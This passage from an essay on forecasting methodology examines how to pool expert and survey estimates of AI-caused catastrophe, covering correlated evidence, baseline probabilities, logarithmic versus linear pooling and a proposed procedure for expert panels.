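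The definition of the event explains much of the difference. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, 800 times the Delphi study's threshold for deaths. Estimates within the Institute's own panel also varied with the definition. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 1% to 5% chance of the larger catastrophe by the same year.

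Estimates with different time horizons are harder to reconcile. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes this correctly in its text, but its summary changes the horizon to "this decade", which shortens it from ten years to four. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

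Converting such figures to a common date requires an assumption about how long the risk lasts. A 10% risk over the next decade becomes 54% by 2100 if the same risk recurs every decade, but stays close to 10% if almost all the danger falls in the next ten years. The experts presumably disagree about this too, so estimates with different horizons are best left unpooled.

### What the experts have in common

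Optimists and pessimists on the Institute's 2026 panel agreed on one of the main arguments, that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Panelists disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. The two sides interpreted the same facts differently, and the summary of their reasons includes no facts that only one side had.

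Many of the experts had also exchanged views before giving their final answers, so those answers already reflect other people's opinions. The tournament's participants spent months in teams set up to share their reasoning, and the Delphi experts could see the group's views before revising their own.

In 2023 the Institute ran an *adversarial collaboration*, a joint project between people who disagree, to test how far discussion could narrow their differences. Eleven people who were sceptical of AI risk and eleven who were worried about it spent about two months reading and debating. Their estimates hardly moved, and at the end the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, while the median worried participant put it at 20%. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and could change their minds, but even the best of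 these would have closed only a small part of the gap. Much of the remaining disagreement concerned the longer run and where the burden of proof lies. Sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes and how rarely anything threatens a whole species, and the worried group from the thought that humans would struggle to control something more capable than themselves.

Disagreement that persists after discussion is the strongest evidence about how much the experts' information overlaps. If people still disagree by a factor of 200 in odds after telling each other their reasons, most of the difference comes from their starting probabilities or from how they weigh the same evidence. A multiplicative rule would count that difference as private evidence to be combined.

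The 2026 panel gives some indirect support for the idea that experts and superforecasters know similar things about AI but start from different views of unprecedented events. Their forecasts were close on nearer and more ordinary events. The median probability of an AI-driven harm event by 2050 was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters, and both groups gave a 50% chance that a major government would restrict an AI release by 2030. The tournament's eightfold gap was on a question about extinction, though the tournament also surveyed partly different people.

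Staff at the leading laboratories, who see unreleased models and internal tests, certainly have some private evidence. AI Impacts' survey probably underrepresents them, because these companies now publish less at the conferences it samples from. But colleagues in one laboratory share this evidence, so ten of them should count for little more than one. People also move between laboratories. Irving has worked at two, and so has Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation in September 2026 prompted Hubinger's statement.

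A separate problem is that people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer the survey. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and received 2,052 responses, of which it analysed 1,580. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online summary of the 2023 round, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered a severe case in which worried researchers were three times as likely to respond. The 40% of respondents who gave a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad would then correspond to about 20% of researchers. The same assumption would reduce the 51% in the 2024 survey to 26%, putting the true median below 10%.

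Palisade Research's 2026 interviews with current and former laboratory staff are a clearer case of selection. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report by SMARTmania, mentions that Palisade approached people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented, as Palisade itself acknowledges. One interviewee, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. He may have excellent reasons, but an organisation looking for worried people in a large industry would find a dozen of them whether the true risk was 1% or 30%, so finding that many has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The choice of respondents can greatly affect a survey's results. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an older survey of 44 people, pointed out that its estimates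 were notably higher than those in three earlier anonymous surveys with somewhat similar questions.

Language models are an extreme case of overlap. Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. In total, 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. Adding them to a pool of researchers would count the researchers' published answers again.

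No one has measured the correlation r between these experts' evidence. For ordinary AI researchers, a value of 0.8 or more seems reasonable to me, since most of them have probably learned little about human extinction that their colleagues don't know. The wide spread of their answers is compatible with a high correlation, because different starting probabilities and careless reading also produce spread. Such judgments are also noisy. In the same survey, researchers in 2024 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2042, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated only by 2098.

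### One hundred respondents at 5%

Suppose that 100 respondents each give an AI catastrophe 5%, and that all of them would have started from 1%. Moving from odds of 1/99 to odds of 1/19 takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5.2. If the respondents' evidence is conditionally independent, three of them already take the group to 59%, and five take it to 97.5%. With all 100, the odds are

(1/99) × 5.2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁶⁹

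which is as good as certainty. Every respondent thinks that the catastrophe will very probably not happen, and the rule makes it more certain than tomorrow's sunrise.

A hundred identical answers would also be nearly impossible if the respondents' evidence were independent. In the normal model from the discussion of partial overlap, separate evidence of this average strength would spread the middle 90% of reports from about 0.3% to 51%. A common source explains the identical answers much better.

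The pooled probability falls as the correlation r increases, from 97% at r = 0.2 to 21% at r = 0.5 and 7% at r = 0.8. It is below 50% for any correlation above 0.35.

Multiplying experts' likelihood ratios is no safer when the experts disagree. Suppose each of the 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration gave her group's median estimate, 0.12% or 20%, and that their evidence was independent. If they all started from 1%, the pooled probability is 99.9%. If they started from 2%, it is 0.06%. The combined likelihood ratio for one sceptic and one worried participant is 2.9 in the first case and 0.72 in the second, and with 11 such pairs, the rule raises that ratio to the eleventh power. Nobody could say whether such a panel had started from 1% or 2%, so the rule gives no useful estimate.

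### The 2024 survey under different assumptions

The exponent rule gives more useful results when applied to the 2024 survey, whose respondents at least answered one question. Some researchers answer 0%, as the 2023 spread shows, and a single zero would bring the logarithmic pool to zero. The median, 10%, can stand in for the average of the log odds. With hundreds of respondents, the effective number of experts is practically at its upper limit of 1/r. So the pooled odds are

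baseline odds × (odds of 10% / baseline odds)^(1/r)

| Correlation r | Baseline 0.1% | Baseline 1% | Baseline 2% | Baseline 5% | Baseline 10% | Baseline 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | >99.9% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 68.8% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 92.5% | 55.0% | 37.7% | 19.0% | 10% | 4.7% |
| 0.8 | 26.5% | 16.8% | 14.5% | 11.8% | 10% | 8.3% |
| 0.9 | 15.8% | 12.7% | 11.8% | 10.8% | 10% | 9.2% |
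| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The baseline already includes the well-known public arguments about AI risk. Someone who thinks those arguments alone justify 10% should keep the estimate at 10%, however correlated the researchers' evidence is. Someone who thinks they justify 20% should go below 10%, because the typical researcher must then have found private reasons to be less worried.

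At a correlation of 0.2, the survey could support almost any conclusion. At 0.8, any baseline between 1% and 10% gives an estimate between 10% and 17%. If the correlation is as high as the evidence about overlap suggests, the survey supports roughly that range, before any correction for who chose to answer. The estimate would be much lower if worried researchers really were three times as likely to respond.

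The median rose from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024. Part of the rise may come from a different set of respondents, but suppose that all of it was a response to public news, which would need a likelihood ratio of 2.1. With a baseline of 1% and r = 0.5, the 2023 median gives a pooled probability of 21.5%, and news of that strength should raise it to 36.7%. If the pooler uses the 2024 median but leaves the baseline at 1%, she counts the news twice and gets 55%. To get 36.7%, she also has to raise the baseline to 2.1%.

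### A procedure for a panel

Someone who can still choose the questions can avoid much of this guesswork. The following procedure collects what the exponent rule needs:

1. Fix one event, one horizon and any conditions. "AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period that ends by 2100" is precise enough, while "AI goes catastrophically wrong" isn't.
2. Before any discussion, have each member write down her probability, her starting probability, and the evidence that moved her from one to the other. Collect the answers anonymously.
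3. Pool the starting probabilities, using the median if some are extremely low, and publish the result.
4. List the arguments that several members used. Average their likelihood ratios for each argument and apply it to the starting probability once. The result is the baseline.
5. Divide each member's odds by the baseline odds, and combine the remainders with the exponent 1/(1 + (n − 1)r). Treat members who share inside knowledge, such as colleagues from one laboratory, as a single source.
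6. Repeat the calculation for every plausible baseline and correlation, and report the whole range. Print the median and the mean of the original answers next to it.

The shared arguments in step 4 need to be ones that every member used. If only some members know an argument, the simplest approach is to explain it to the others and ask everyone to revise.

Suppose five experts report probabilities of AI catastrophe of 3%, 5%, 8%, 10% and 30%. Their starting probabilities have a median of 1%, and all five used the same public arguments, whose combined likelihood ratio averages 4 across the panel. Updating 1% by that ratio gives a baseline of 3.9%. The pooled probability is 13.8% with r = 0.5 and 9.0% with r = 0.9. If the public arguments' ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 8, the pooled probability ranges from about 9% to 20% across both values of r. The logarithmic pool of the five reports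 is 8.5%, and their mean is 11.2%. Starting from 1% and multiplying all five experts' likelihood ratios as if they were independent would give 99.8%.

When the risk depends heavily on some condition, the panel should estimate the probability of that condition separately. The 2026 panel's median probabilities of a catastrophe by 2100 were 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. If those were the only two possibilities and rapid progress had a 30% chance, the overall probability would be 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%. The law of total probability requires this weighted arithmetic average because the two figures are conditional on different scenarios. Averaging their log odds with the same weights would incorrectly give 3.3%. Separate estimates also show whether members disagree about how fast AI will progress or about how dangerous rapid progress would be.

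The procedure can use experts' guesses about one another's forecasts in place of a stated baseline. The 2022 tournament asked participants for such guesses, so collecting them on this subject is feasible. But all these estimates of the baseline work badly when it is close to zero, as it may be for AI catastrophe.

### Can anyone defend a baseline for an unprecedented event?

There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, as saying that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". But he also thought a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable.

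But avoiding the baseline doesn't solve the problem. Upco has a baseline of 50%, and the logarithmic pool has none only because it treats the experts as a single source, which is a strong assumption about what they know. Anyone who pools the 10% estimates is assuming something about how they relate to one another.

The baseline also doesn't have to be a frequency, because a panel that can estimate the event's probability can usually try to estimate it from their shared evidence alone. That estimate may be poor, and how much that matters depends on the correlation, r. In the table for the 2024 survey, moving the baseline from 0.1% to 10% changes the answer from 26.5% to 10% when r is 0.8, and from 92.5% to 10% when r is 0.5.

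The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who claims that experts have a lot of independent evidence about AI catastrophe and multiplies their likelihood ratios, because the result would depend mainly on a number that nobody knows to within a factor of ten. A panel with that much private evidence should disclose it so that the members can judge it together. Where the baseline itself is in dispute, as it is between the sceptics and the worried participants, it is better to report a result for each camp than an average that hides the dispute.

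### Very low reports

A few tiny probabilities can greatly lower a logarithmic pool, and forecasts of extinction include many. In the 2022 tournament, the fifth percentile of forecasts for extinction from AI by 2100 was about one in a million, excluding seven people who said exactly zero. If nine experts say 10% and a tenth says one in a million, the mean is 9% but the logarithmic pool is 3.4%.

To go from 2% to one in a million, an expert needs evidence about 20,000 times more probable if there will be no catastrophe than if there will be one. The twelve chips in Edwards's experiment had a likelihood ratio of about 30. No test or argument about a technology that doesn't exist yet has a ratio anywhere near 20,000. The expert who reported one in a million almost certainly started from a very low probability, or meant "negligible".

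If she really did start at one in a million and has seen nothing to change her mind, dividing out her starting probability leaves a likelihood ratio of 1, so she has no effect on how the panel weighs the evidence. She still affects the pooled starting probability, which is why step 3 uses the median there. The same test applies to very high reports. Someone who says 99% after starting from 2% is claiming a likelihood ratio of nearly 5,000.

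Arithmetic averaging is also sensitive to extreme estimates, particularly high ones. In the 2023 survey, the mean was more than three times the median. The 5% of researchers who gave estimates of 70% or more account for at least 3.5 of the mean's 16.2 percentage points. Anyone who rejects the logarithmic pool because of a few estimates near zero should be just as uneasy about the mean.

### Which average suits a decision

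Decisions about rare disasters usually depend on expected losses, which are proportional to probabilities. This gives linear pooling an advantage in some cases.

Suppose a government is considering a safety measure that would cut the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, whatever that chance is. The measure is worth its cost if the chance is above 5%. Half of the government's advisers put the chance at 20% and half at 0.12%, like the two groups in the adversarial collaboration. The government should adopt the measure if it uses the linear pool, which is 10.1%, but not if it uses the logarithmic pool, which is 1.7%.

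If the government thinks one of the two camps is roughly right but has no idea which, it should use the linear pool. There is an even chance that the measure removes two percentage points of risk and an even chance that it removes almost none, so on average it removes about one point, a tenth of the linear pool's 10.1%. The logarithmic pool would suit a government that treats the two camps' estimates as imprecise readings from the same instrument, with the right figure probably somewhere in between. The first description seems more accurate to me, because two months of debate barely moved either camp.

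The usual objection to a linear pool is that it doesn't update properly if its weights are fixed. The government can avoid this by revising the weights as news arrives, as Raiffa's rule does. Suppose an event occurs that the worried camp had thought 50% likely and the sceptics 5% likely, and neither camp changes its estimate of catastrophe. The weights move from 50:50 to 91:9, and the pooled probability rises from 10.1% to 18.2%. But the adversarial collaboration found few near-term events that would separate the camps, so the weights will probably move slowly.

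People in the same camp share a view of the world and differ mostly in how they interpret it, so averaging their log odds or taking the median makes more sense within a camp than across camps. A government could therefore take the median of each camp and combine the medians linearly, using weights that it states openly. It would have to defend those weights, even if they were equal.

Some decisions don't require choosing a pooling rule. If a measure is worth taking at a 5% chance of catastrophe, the 2024 survey supports it for every combination in the table except those with a baseline of 20% and a correlation of 0.5 or lower. An official deciding on that measure can act without settling how the researchers' evidence overlaps, provided that she trusts the survey's median. It is harder for her to judge whether the researchers who didn't answer would have brought the median below 5%.
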